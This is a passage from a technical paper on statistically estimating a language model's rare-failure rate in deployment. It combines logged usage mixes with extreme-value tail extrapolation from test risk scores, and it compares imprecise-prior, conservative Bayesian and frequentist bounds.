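$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln R)\approx\frac GM+\sum_k s_k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln q_k),\qquad G=\sum_k\frac{s_k^2}{w_k}-1 .$$

In the running example with exponential tails, G is 118, so the mix part is 0.012 and the tail part is 0.383. The table gives the limit in each case.

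| What grows | What remains | What to collect next |
|---|---|---|
| The log only | The whole tail part, 0.383 | Tests |
| The tests only | The whole mix part, 0.012 | Logged queries, especially from rare risky categories |
| Both in proportion, fixed threshold | No variance in the limit, but the mix stays at 3% of the total on the way | Mostly tests |
| Both, with a rising threshold | No variance in the limit, but the tail part shrinks more slowly than the mix part | Tests that score close to failure |
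| Deployment, with a falling target rate | A tail part that grows like $L^2/r$, or $L^4/(4r)$ with a free shape | More exceedances |
| The log within each period, while the mix drifts | $G/(\varphi+1)$, here 0.118 | Early queries from the new period |
| Tests at one threshold, with the wrong tail form | A bias that neither interval includes | Tests above a higher threshold |

### When only one sample grows

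If the log grows without limit and the tests do not, the posterior for the mix narrows to a point, and R becomes a sum of uncertain failure rates with known weights. In the example, the variance of log R falls only from 0.395 to 0.383, and R is still uncertain by a factor of 3.4 in each direction. The posterior for R also stays skewed, because the tail posteriors become normal only as exceedances accumulate. An endless log would still settle the share of a category like D that did not appear in the first 10,000 queries.

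If the number of tests grows but the deployment log does not, the log variance falls toward 0.012, which corresponds to a factor of 1.24. The tail part of the variance equals the mix part only after about 32 times as many tests, or 65,000 per category. If the tail's shape is unknown, it takes about 540 times as many, or 1.1 million per category. More testing does not improve the estimate of D's share, which still depends on the prior.

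Xie and colleagues prove a matching result for stochastic simulation. With a fixed amount of real-world data, their credible interval converges to the one for input uncertainty alone as the simulation budget grows. When the real-world data grow too, it converges to the true answer, provided the input model is flexible enough to represent the truth.

### When both grow in proportion

Suppose the testers run $\nu_k$ tests in category k for every logged query and keep the threshold and the failure level fixed. A constant share $\zeta_k$ of the tests then exceeds the threshold, so $r_k=\zeta_k\nu_kM$. With exponential tails, the ratio of the mix part to the tail part is

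$$\frac{\text{mix}}{\text{tail}}=\frac{G}{\sum_k s_k^2\,(1+L_k^2)/(\zeta_k\nu_k)} .$$

$M$ cancels, so the ratio is the same at every sample size. In the example, $\nu_k$ is 0.2 and $\zeta_k$ is 0.05, which gives a ratio of 0.031. With a free shape, the ratio approaches about 0.002, although the formula for that case is reliable only for large samples. If one category accounts for all the risk, the ratio is $(r_k/m_k)/(1+L_k^2)$.

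On the natural scale, the mix's share of the variance of R rises to 3% as sample sizes grow, the same limit as on the log scale. At the original sample size, the mix contributed 1.4% of the variance and the product term 0.8%. The product term shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of the sample size, so it soon becomes negligible.

### Why the threshold has to rise

A fixed threshold leaves a fixed error in the tail model, so in asymptotic theory the threshold rises with the sample size. As in the theorem by Dombry and colleagues, the number of exceedances $r$ must grow without bound ($r\to\infty$) while their share of the $n$ tests shrinks to zero ($r/n\to0$). Beirlant, Joossens and Segers (2009), in *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, explain that the first condition makes estimation feasible and the second makes the approximation valid.

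How slowly r must grow depends on how fast the excesses approach the generalized Pareto form. A second-order parameter ρ, which is zero or negative, describes that speed. When ρ is negative, the approximation error shrinks roughly like $(r/n)^{|\rho|}$. The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt r$. For the approximation error to become negligible by comparison, r has to grow more slowly than

$$n^{\,2|\rho|/(1+2|\rho|)} .$$

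Beirlant and colleagues give ρ = −1/2 for Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The number of exceedances must then grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, so a hundred times as many tests allow fewer than ten times as many exceedances. This limit doesn't apply to the log, because every logged query is used to estimate the mix.

If L stayed the same, the ratio of mix to tail variance would fall towards zero. But the failure level is fixed, so the extrapolation also gets shorter as the threshold rises. The next table shows category C, with an exponential tail, when the log and the tests grow together and the number of exceedances grows like $n^{2/3}$.

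| Size of both samples | Exceedances | L | Tail variance | Mix variance | Mix / tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 6.9 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10% |
| × 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.0022 | 0.00005 | 2.3% |
| × 1 million | 1 million | 2.3 | $6.3\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-8}$ | 0.8% |
| × 1 billion | 100 million | 0 | $1\times10^{-8}$ | $5\times10^{-11}$ | 0.5% |

In the last row the threshold has reached the failure level, so fitting a tail amounts to counting failures. From then on the ratio stays at 0.5%, which is the expected number of failures in C's tests divided by the number of logged queries from C. Tail uncertainty therefore becomes more dominant as the threshold rises, but for a fixed failure level this stops once the threshold reaches that level. The sample sizes in the last two rows are unrealistically large, and for any test set that someone might actually run, most of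 the estimate still comes from extrapolation.

### Rarer failures as deployment grows

The acceptable failure rate often falls as deployment grows. If traffic rises a hundredfold and the operator wants no more failures than before, the acceptable rate falls a hundredfold. Jones and colleagues set up their forecasts this way, using the 99th percentile of elicitation probability for 100 queries and the 99.99th for 10,000. They note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Every tenfold drop in the acceptable rate adds 2.3 to L.

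A theorem in the 2006 textbook by de Haan and Ferreira, *Extreme Value Theory*, gives the error of a tail-probability estimate in this setting. Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, restate it with its conditions. In the notation used here, let q be the true probability of passing the failure level, which may fall as n grows, and let $L=\ln\big(r/(nq)\big)$. The conditions are:

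- The n test scores are independent draws from one distribution, whose excesses approach a generalized Pareto form with shape ξ > −1/2.
- The number of exceedances grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of the tests.
- The excesses approach that form at a regular rate, with ρ < 0, or with ρ = 0 if ξ is negative. The approximation error becomes negligible compared with $1/\sqrt r$.
- L grows without limit, but slowly enough that $w_\xi(L)/\sqrt r\to0$, where

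$$w_\xi(L)=e^{-\xi L}\int_0^L v\,e^{\xi v}\,dv .$$

Then, in the limit,

$$\frac{\sqrt r}{w_\xi(L)}\left(\frac{\hat q}{q}-1\right)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2(\xi)\big).$$

For the moment estimator, which uses averages of the log scores and their squares, $\sigma^2(\xi)$ is $1+\xi^2$ when $\xi \ge 0$. Litvinova and Silvapulle give a longer expression for negative ξ. At ξ = 0, $w_\xi(L)$ is $L^2/2$ and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so the variance of ln q is approximately $L^4/(4r)$.

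This is the leading term of the free-shape formula used earlier. At moderate distances it is too large, giving 5.7 instead of 3.4 in category C and 34 instead of 24 in B. More seriously, the example is far from the theorem's limit. With 100 exceedances, $w_0(L)/\sqrt r$ should be close to zero, but it is 2.4 in C, 5.9 in B and 11.9 in A.

How quickly the error grows with distance depends on the sign of the shape parameter $\xi$. For a heavy tail ($\xi > 0$), $w_\xi(L)$ eventually grows only like $L/\xi$. For a bounded tail ($\xi < 0$), it grows like $e^{|\xi|L}/\xi^2$, a power of the ratio between the two probabilities, because a small error in the estimated endpoint has a very large effect near the endpoint. Normally distributed scores have $\xi = 0$ and $\rho = 0$, so the theorem does not cover them. This gap matters because a risk score could easily have a tail like the normal distribution's.

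If the testers know that the tail is exponential, the error grows more slowly. Beirlant and colleagues prove the corresponding results for heavy-tailed data, whose logarithms have an approximately exponential tail. With a standard estimator and negligible bias, the relative variance is $(1+L^2)/r$ when $L$ approaches a constant, and $L^2/r$ when $L$ keeps growing but $L/\sqrt r$ tends to zero. Both match the exponential formula used throughout the running example.

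Suppose the target rate in C is 1,000 times lower, which doubles L to 13.8. Instead of 100 exceedances, keeping the same log variance would take about 390 with an exponential tail, or 2,040 with a free shape. Direct counting would need 1,000 times as many tests for the same precision. The required number of exceedances grows only with a power of the logarithm of the target rate, which makes extrapolation attractive but also makes the estimate depend heavily on the assumed tail.

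As the target failure gets rarer, the mix part has an upper limit for a given number of logged queries, but the tail part has no such limit for a given number of exceedances. The category with the heaviest tail comes to account for nearly all the risk, and G approaches $1/w_k-1$ for that category. In the example, G cannot exceed 499, its value if C accounted for all the risk, so the mix part cannot exceed 0.05 with 10,000 logged queries.

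Litvinova and Silvapulle compared the normal approximation with a bootstrap, in which they redrew the data and repeated the estimate many times, in samples of realistic size. In simulations of 200 or 1,000 observations from nine distributions, the bootstrap's intervals had better coverage in most cases. They also estimated the chance of a Danish fire-insurance claim above 300 million kroner, more than any of the 2,156 recorded claims. The two methods gave similar intervals for this chance, and the estimate was stable when they used anywhere from the 45 to the 105 largest claims.

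But their simulated samples would exceed the target level between 0.25 and 5 times on average. For 2,000 test queries, the averages are 0.1 in C, 0.002 in B and 0.00002 in A. The bootstrap's good results therefore apply to cases close to C and provide little evidence about B or A.

### A mix that keeps changing

All these limits assume a single fixed mix. If the mix varies from period to period around a stable average, with the concentration φ of the hierarchical prior, then even a perfect record of past periods leaves the next one uncertain. Suppose the assessor has logs from T periods, each with M queries, and uses their average to forecast the next period. The mix part of the log variance is then

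$$\frac{G}{\varphi+1}\left(1+\frac1T\right)+\frac{G\,\varphi}{(\varphi+1)\,T M} .$$

Longer logs remove only the last term. More periods also remove the 1/T, because they improve the estimate of the average mix. Neither removes $G/(\varphi+1)$, which comes from the difference between the next period's mix and the average.

With φ = 1,000, that remaining variance is about 0.118 in the example. The total mix part of the variance is 0.248 with one week's log of 10,000 queries, 0.134 with eight such weeks, and 0.120 with fifty. These figures treat φ as known.

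Once the average mix is known, drift makes up 24% of the log variance, compared with 3% for sampling error in the original log. With ten times as many exceedances, the tails' contribution to the variance falls to 0.038 and drift makes up about 75% of the total. Drift overtakes the tails as the larger source at about 325 exceedances per category. Without drift, the testers would need ten times that number before uncertainty about the mix contributed as much variance as the tails.

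The delta method is slightly inaccurate here, because C's weekly share has a standard deviation of 71% of its mean and ln R curves noticeably over that range. Integrating over the Dirichlet, with the failure rates fixed, gives a variance of about 0.10 instead of 0.118. This changes the two percentages to roughly 20% and 72% but doesn't change the conclusion.

Data from the new period does help. If the average mix is known, M′ queries from the current week reduce the variance to $G/(\varphi+M'+1)$. The first 1,000 queries halve it, and 10,000 bring it down to 0.011. This is useful for monitoring a deployed system but comes too late for deciding whether to deploy it. Jones and colleagues similarly note that beta tests can partly correct for differences between evaluation and deployment queries but cannot handle changes over time.

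Independent weekly swings mostly cancel over a year, so an assessor should decide what period R refers to before choosing whether to pay for more tests or more frequent logs.

### A wrong tail form

The interval reflects drift in the deployment mix if the assessor models it, but it does not reflect the error from assuming the wrong tail form. More tests at the same threshold do not remove that error.

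Beirlant and colleagues use a test distribution that shows the problem: a mixture of two tails that are exponential on a logarithmic scale. Two thirds of the observations come from a group whose tail has a decay rate of 4, and one third from a group with a decay rate of 2. A usage category could look like this if most of its queries were clumsy and a minority were more dangerous. The slower-decaying group produces about 81% of the exceedances above the 5% threshold, and nearly all of them much further out.

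Suppose the scores in all three categories follow this mixture, and the testers have unlimited tests but keep the 5% threshold. Suppose also that the best-fitting exponential tail gives the failure rates in the running example. The table compares those rates with the true rates and with the rates from a generalized Pareto tail that matches the mean and variance of the excesses.

| | Exponential fit | Truth | Generalized Pareto fit |
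|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in A | $1.0\times10^{-8}$ | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Failure rate in B | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | $5.1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Failure rate in C | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $7.9\times10^{-5}$ | $9.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| Aggregate rate R | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | $4.2\times10^{-7}$ | $9.2\times10^{-7}$ |

The exponential fit gives half the true value of R, because the faster-decaying group steepens the fitted slope. Freeing the shape parameter gives a value of about 0.04, which fits the slight bend just above the threshold but continues it indefinitely, so the estimate of R is more than twice the true value. In both cases the error grows with the extrapolation distance.

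With 100 exceedances per category, the testers would have little chance of noticing that the shape is 0.04 rather than zero, because its standard error is 0.1. It would take roughly 2,000 exceedances in a category for the difference to reach two standard errors. Extra data would also make the estimate look more reliable than it is. With 10,000 exceedances per category and a very long log, the exponential model's 95% interval for R would run from about $1.8\times10^{-7}$ to $2.3\times10^{-7}$, well below the true value of $4.2\times10^{-7}$. The delta method and the simulation would agree on this interval.

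A factor-of-two error is about as large as the 95% range that drift alone would produce. But drift raises R in some periods and lowers it in others, while the error from the tail form has the same sign every time, so averaging over more periods does not reduce that error.

Raising the threshold reduces the error in R. If the testers fit the exponential tail to the top 0.5% of scores instead of the top 5%, almost all the exceedances come from the slower-decaying group, and R comes out only about 6% too low. To keep 100 exceedances per category, they would need 20,000 tests per category instead of 2,000. The extra tests would be well worth running in this example, but the testers could not have learned that from the original 2,000 scores.

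An alternative is to model the departure from the limiting form. Beirlant and colleagues do this with the extended Pareto distribution, which adds a term for the departure and removes the leading bias at moderate thresholds. They also show that correcting the shape estimate alone isn't enough, because the estimated tail probability at a fixed extrapolation distance can be biased even when the shape estimate is not. The extra term makes the estimates less precise. For the mixture in the table, the variance of the estimated tail index is four times that of the simplest estimator, so 100 exceedances give the precision that the simplest estimator gets from 25.

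Beirlant and colleagues tried the method on 371 large car-insurance claims. They estimated the probability of a claim above 7 million euros at about 0.75%, close to the observed rate of 3 in 371. However, this checks the method within the range of the data, and no comparable check is possible for a usage category with no observed failures.

Bayesian intervals need the same correction. *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (2025) studies models fitted to the largest value in each block of a series. Its credible intervals for extreme levels have the right coverage in the limit if the bias term is zero. Otherwise the intervals must include an estimate of the bias, which is hard to obtain.

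More flexible models avoid some of these errors but not this one. Xie and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong family of distributions leaves an error that does not vanish with more data, and they use a mixture model that adds components as needed to fit the data. Under suitable conditions, its posterior converges weakly to the true input distribution, so the estimated probabilities of ordinary ranges of values become accurate in absolute terms. That is often accurate enough for a queue or a factory. But failure rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$ differ by less than one in a million, so a model can converge in this sense while its estimate of a rare failure rate is still wrong by a factor of 100.

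## Intervals when no single prior can be defended

The calculations so far have used a single prior for each unknown, even where the prior largely determines the answer, as it does for category D's share and for a failure rate estimated from tests without failures. Tunctürk and colleagues tested several language models on the same task and calculated each model's expected failure rate under a set of priors. For a model that failed in 30 of 70 runs, the expected rate ranged from 0.423 to 0.437 depending on the prior. For a model that never failed in 70 runs, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.026, a factor of roughly 90.

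Two careful assessors can therefore report very different values of R from the same data. They can instead carry a set of priors through the calculation and report the range of answers, or report only the worst answer that the evidence allows. Both approaches make the result less precise, and much more precision is lost for failure rates than for shares.

### A range for each share

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley proposed in 1996, fixes the total weight of the prior but not how that weight is divided among the categories. Let s be the total, measured in queries (it is unrelated to the risk share $s_k$). If a fraction $t_k$ of it goes to category k, the posterior mean of that category's share is $(m_k+s\,t_k)/(M+s)$. Letting $t_k$ take every value from zero to one gives the range

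$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\;\le\;\mathrm{E}[w_k]\;\le\;\frac{m_k+s}{M+s}.$$

The table applies this to category C and to the hypothetical category D, which has no logged queries.

| Category | Logged queries | Range, s = 1 | Range, s = 2 | 95% credible interval, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 of 10,000 | 0.200% to 0.210% | 0.200% to 0.220% | 0.13% to 0.31% |
| D | 0 of 10,000 | 0 to 0.010% | 0 to 0.020% | 0.00025% to 0.037% |

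The ranges show how far the posterior mean moves when the prior changes. Unlike credible intervals, they leave out sampling error, which is why C's range is so much narrower than its credible interval. To include both sources of uncertainty, the assessor can take the lowest 2.5% quantile and the highest 97.5% quantile that any prior in the set produces. With s = 1, this gives 0.12% to 0.31% for C, almost the same as the interval from the flat prior alone, so doubt about the prior hardly matters for C. For D it gives 0 to 0.037%. If no query from D appears, the lower limit for D stays at zero however long the log becomes.

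For fixed failure rates, the expected value of R is highest when the whole prior weight goes to the most dangerous category and lowest when it goes to the safest, so the width of its range is

$$\frac{s\,(q_{\max}-q_{\min})}{M+s}.$$

With s = 1 and only categories A, B and C, the width is 2.4% of R. Adding D, with its assumed failure rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, raises the width to 24% of the original R, or 48% if s = 2.

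This formula does not depend on the number of categories. Splitting D into a thousand subcategories raised its expected share to 9.1% when each had a prior count of 1, but here it leaves D's upper limit at 0.010% because the subcategories share one prior weight. For the same reason, the assessor cannot add up the subcategories' separate upper limits to get the limit for D. The assessor still has to choose s, but s is a single number with a plain meaning, and its effect on the answer is easy to show.

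The same formula is much less useful for failure rates. If each category has had 2,000 tests without a failure and s = 1, each category's expected rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 2,001. R then lies between zero and $5.0\times10^{-4}$, and the upper end is about 2,400 times the extrapolated estimate. A narrower range requires either a smaller set of priors or information from the risk scores.

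### Ranges of priors for failure rates

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take the first course in their method, HIP-LLM. It groups related categories into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and pools the success rates within each domain. If $\theta$ is the success rate in one category, the model is

$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu\big),\qquad \mu\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a,b),\qquad \nu\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(c,d).$$

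Here μ is the average success rate in the domain, and ν sets how closely its categories cluster around that average. The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a fixed value. The software computes the posterior at many settings within those ranges and reports an envelope, the band between the lowest and highest results.

Setting a separate range for each parameter can admit priors that the assessor never meant to include, and these may set the ends of the envelope. The paper describes an assessor who thinks that the success rate in a domain is between 0.8 and 0.9, and who translates this belief into ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b. The prior mean of μ is a/(a + b), so a = 8 with b = 4 gives 0.67, well outside the stated belief.

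HIP-LLM allows random usage weights, but its main experiment fixed them by dataset size, at 0.149 for coding and 0.851 for reasoning. Another experiment varied the weight of the harder reading questions within the reasoning domain, using 0.10, 0.517 and 0.90. GPT-4o's results changed a great deal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's changed only slightly because its scores on the easier and harder questions were close, at 90% and 84%.

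A simulation with a known overall success rate of 0.5860 compared three fixed profiles. The table gives the results for 1,900 tests over four categories, the smaller of two sample sizes.

| Profile used | Range of posterior medians across priors | Widest 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to dataset sizes | 0.5713 to 0.5751 | 0.5528 to 0.5937 | 0.041 |
| True profile with 20% noise | 0.5698 to 0.5774 | 0.5421 to 0.6048 | 0.063 |
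| True profile | 0.5738 to 0.5816 | 0.5446 to 0.6100 | 0.065 |

Changing the prior moved the median by only about a tenth of the interval's width, as expected when roughly 40% of the tests fail. More worryingly, the wrong profile based on dataset sizes produced the narrowest interval, because it puts the most weight on the categories with the most tests and the method treats that weighting as certain. All three intervals contain the true value here, but one cannot tell from their widths that a profile is wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of profile uncertainty is simplified.

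### A range for the mix in a multi-agent system

Tunctürk and colleagues apply HIP-LLM's failure-rate envelopes to a system of three language models and also let the mix vary. The system extracts a chemical's official hazard statements from saved European Chemicals Agency web pages. Each model reads the page, and a majority vote combines their answers. The researchers ran each model ten times on each of nine substances and excluded three calls that failed because of server errors, leaving 267 valid calls.

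They divided the substances into those with a single hazard statement and those with two or more, and declared that the first category made up 20% of use and the second 80%. The combined system's calculated failure rate was between 0.001 and 0.034 in the first category and between 0.044 and 0.069 in the second. With the declared weights, the overall envelope runs from 0.036 to 0.062, a width of 0.0264.

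They then let the first category's share range from 0.05 to 0.35. The lowest overall rate now combines the low failure rates with the largest share of easy substances, and the highest combines the high failure rates with the smallest share:

$$0.35\times0.0010+0.65\times0.0443=0.029,\qquad 0.05\times0.0336+0.95\times0.0691=0.067 .$$

The envelope widens to 0.0382, so the mix accounts for 0.0118 of the width, or 31%. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that limited evidence about the models widens the envelope more than limited evidence about usage does. That conclusion depends on the range they chose for the share, which they describe as illustrative. If the share could be anything from zero to one, the envelope would be 0.068 wide and the mix would account for 61% of it.

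The paper recommends the imprecise Dirichlet model but never applies it, because the mix was declared. If the 20% share had come from a log of 27 requests, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.35. The imprecise Dirichlet range for that log, with s = 2, would be only 0.07 wide, so using it alone would have greatly understated the uncertainty about usage. Applying the model to a real log would also require different categories, because the current ones are defined by the number of hazard statements, which is what the system is supposed to find. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest a proxy such as molecular size.

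More seriously, the main analysis counts repeated runs on the same substance as independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the combined system's envelope widened nearly 14-fold, to between 0.048 and 0.407. It then overlapped the envelope for the best single model, so the data could not show which was more reliable. Even this wider envelope contains only posterior means, so it leaves out sampling error.

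### A bound that needs no prior

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they test a reactor's protection system with one mix of simulated emergencies and the real emergencies at the plant follow a different mix. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derive an upper limit for the failure rate under the new mix. The limit requires no prior, but it applies only when every test has succeeded.

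Suppose there were $n_k$ tests in category k. The probability that all of them succeed is $\prod_k(1-q_k)^{n_k}$. For a confidence level of 1 − γ, the method considers every set of failure rates that makes this probability at least γ and finds the highest R among them. Since $(1-q)^n$ is never more than $e^{-nq}$, every such set satisfies

$$\sum_k n_kq_k\le\ln(1/\gamma).$$

The right-hand side works like a budget. Spending one unit of it on category k adds $w_k/n_k$ to R, so the worst case spends everything on the category where this ratio is largest:

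$$R\;\le\;\max_k\left(\frac{w_k}{n_k}\right)\ln(1/\gamma).$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/γ) is about 3.0. The bound is valid for any number of tests, but it is needlessly high if the worst category has fewer than three tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 successful tests in five categories, with only six tests in the rarest. If the mix in use matches the mix in testing, the 95% bound is 0.0010. If the rarest category gains ten percentage points, the formula gives 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. Adding 300 tests to that category limits the increase to a factor of 2.3, even if any category could gain the ten points. Adding 300 tests to every category removes the increase.

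The running example has 2,000 tests per category. If all of them succeeded, the bound would be 0.00135 for the logged mix and at most 0.0015 for any other mix. With equal testing, errors in the deployment mix therefore have little effect on the bound. But the logged-mix bound is about 6,500 times the extrapolated estimate of R, $2.07\times10^{-7}$, because it uses only the absence of failures, not the risk scores. Lowering the bound to that estimate would take at least 14.5 million successful tests, even if they matched the mix perfectly.

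### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only part of a prior, stating the beliefs they can justify, such as 90% confidence that a failure rate is below some target. The method then finds the prior that gives the least favourable posterior among all those consistent with these beliefs.

For tests without failures, the solution can be simple. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence c that a category's failure rate is at most $q_0$, and wants to claim that it is at most a higher value $q_1$. The worst prior puts probability c exactly at $q_0$ and the rest just above $q_1$, where a clean test record is most probable among the rates that would make the claim false. After n successful tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

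$$\frac{c\,(1-q_0)^n}{c\,(1-q_0)^n+(1-c)(1-q_1)^n}.$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that category C's rate is at most $10^{-6}$ and wants to claim a rate below $10^{-4}$. If all 2,000 tests succeeded, confidence in this claim would rise only from 90% to 91.6%. Reaching 95% would take about 7,500 successful tests, whereas a flat prior would require about 30,000. A worst-case method can therefore require fewer tests than a supposedly neutral prior, provided the assessor can justify the initial 90%.

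Using the worst prior in a set can also require far more evidence than using a single prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many successful runs would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. A flat prior requires 4,602 runs. They then keep only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to failure rates below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. The worst prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 runs.

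In their formulas, the extra runs come from where the worst prior puts its probability. The flat prior gives a 99.99% probability to rates above $10^{-4}$, and the worst prior places all of that probability at a rate of about $2.4\times10^{-4}$. This rate is the worst case because a much higher one would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would be less likely to cause a failure in the next 46 runs. The flat prior spreads the same probability evenly up to a rate of one, so the first few thousand successes rule out most of it. Its smaller requirement depends on that even spread, which few assessors would defend if someone pointed it out.

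In the example for category C, a single observed failure would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes would restore it. This is because the stated belief allows all 90% of the probability to be on a rate of exactly zero, which a failure rules out. The assessor can avoid this problem by also stating a lowest plausible rate, if there is evidence for one.

That remedy may not be enough when failures come in several types. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the assessor states a lowest plausible value only for the total failure rate, one failure of known type still reduces confidence to zero permanently, because the worst prior can rule out that type of failure in a reliable monitor. If the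 assessor instead states a lowest plausible rate for each type, confidence can recover, but after about $9\times10^{11}$ initial successes, recovery would take around $10^{13}$ more. An analysis that ignored the failure types would require about a thousand times fewer.

The analysis without failure types is also a worst-case analysis, yet its answer is far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad explain that the worst-case guarantee covers only priors used with the same evidence and the same statistical model. They cite a study by Popov in which worst-case results for a self-driving car that ignored its operating modes were not always more cautious than ordinary Bayesian results that included them. Similarly, an assessor who pools all the test results, states beliefs about R itself and takes the worst prior could still get a lower answer than an ordinary analysis that keeps the categories and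 the deployment mix. When some details are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend computing the worst case for every way the failures could divide among the types and keeping the lowest confidence.

### Whether a worst case can guide a decision

Worst-case methods often fail to distinguish between systems. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the same bound for any two models that pass the same 2,000 tests per category, even if one model's risk scores came close to the failure level and the other's did not. The bound therefore doesn't help an operator choose between the models or decide which category to test next.

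Worst cases for different questions are also hard to combine, because each one uses a different prior. In the 2025 paper, the flat prior requires 4,602 successful runs for 99% confidence in the next 46 and the same number for 90% confidence in the next 500. The worst-case requirements are 46,861 and 49,322, and no single prior produces both. More evidence of success can also lower the guaranteed confidence. In the 2026 paper, an assessor who has some doubt that successive outcomes are independent gains confidence from a clean record at first, but the guaranteed confidence eventually falls to zero as the record grows, because a long clean record might only mean that conditions have stayed favourable.

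Salako and Muhammad call the complaint of excessive conservatism "misguided". They argue that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow, so a confidence of zero means the evidence has not ruled out a very bad system. They developed these methods and are not neutral, but the comparison with the flat prior supports them, because a tenfold difference in the required testing came from an assumption hidden in the single prior. Their argument shows that the worst case is possible, but it may still be too improbable to base a decision on.

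Reporting the full range of results is usually more useful than reporting only the worst case or a single answer. If every prior in the range leads to the same decision, the assessor does not have to defend any one of them. If the decision changes within the range, the assessor has found the assumption that needs evidence. Someone still has to choose the range by setting s, the limits for the hyperparameters or the initial confidence, but readers can see that choice and change it.

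Suppose the operator of the system in the running example will accept an R of up to $10^{-5}$. The prior for category D can't affect the decision, because even with s = 2, the 97.5% upper limit for D's share is 0.056%, which adds only $2.8\times10^{-7}$ to R. But the decision can depend on the prior on the tail shape, because R is about $4.6\times10^{-6}$ (acceptable) if the shape is 0.1 in all three categories and about $2.9\times10^{-5}$ (unacceptable) if it is 0.2. With 100 exceedances per category, a shape of 0.2 is only two standard errors from the estimate of zero, so the data in any one category don't firmly exclude it. The assessor should therefore look for more evidence about the shape instead of refining the prior for D.
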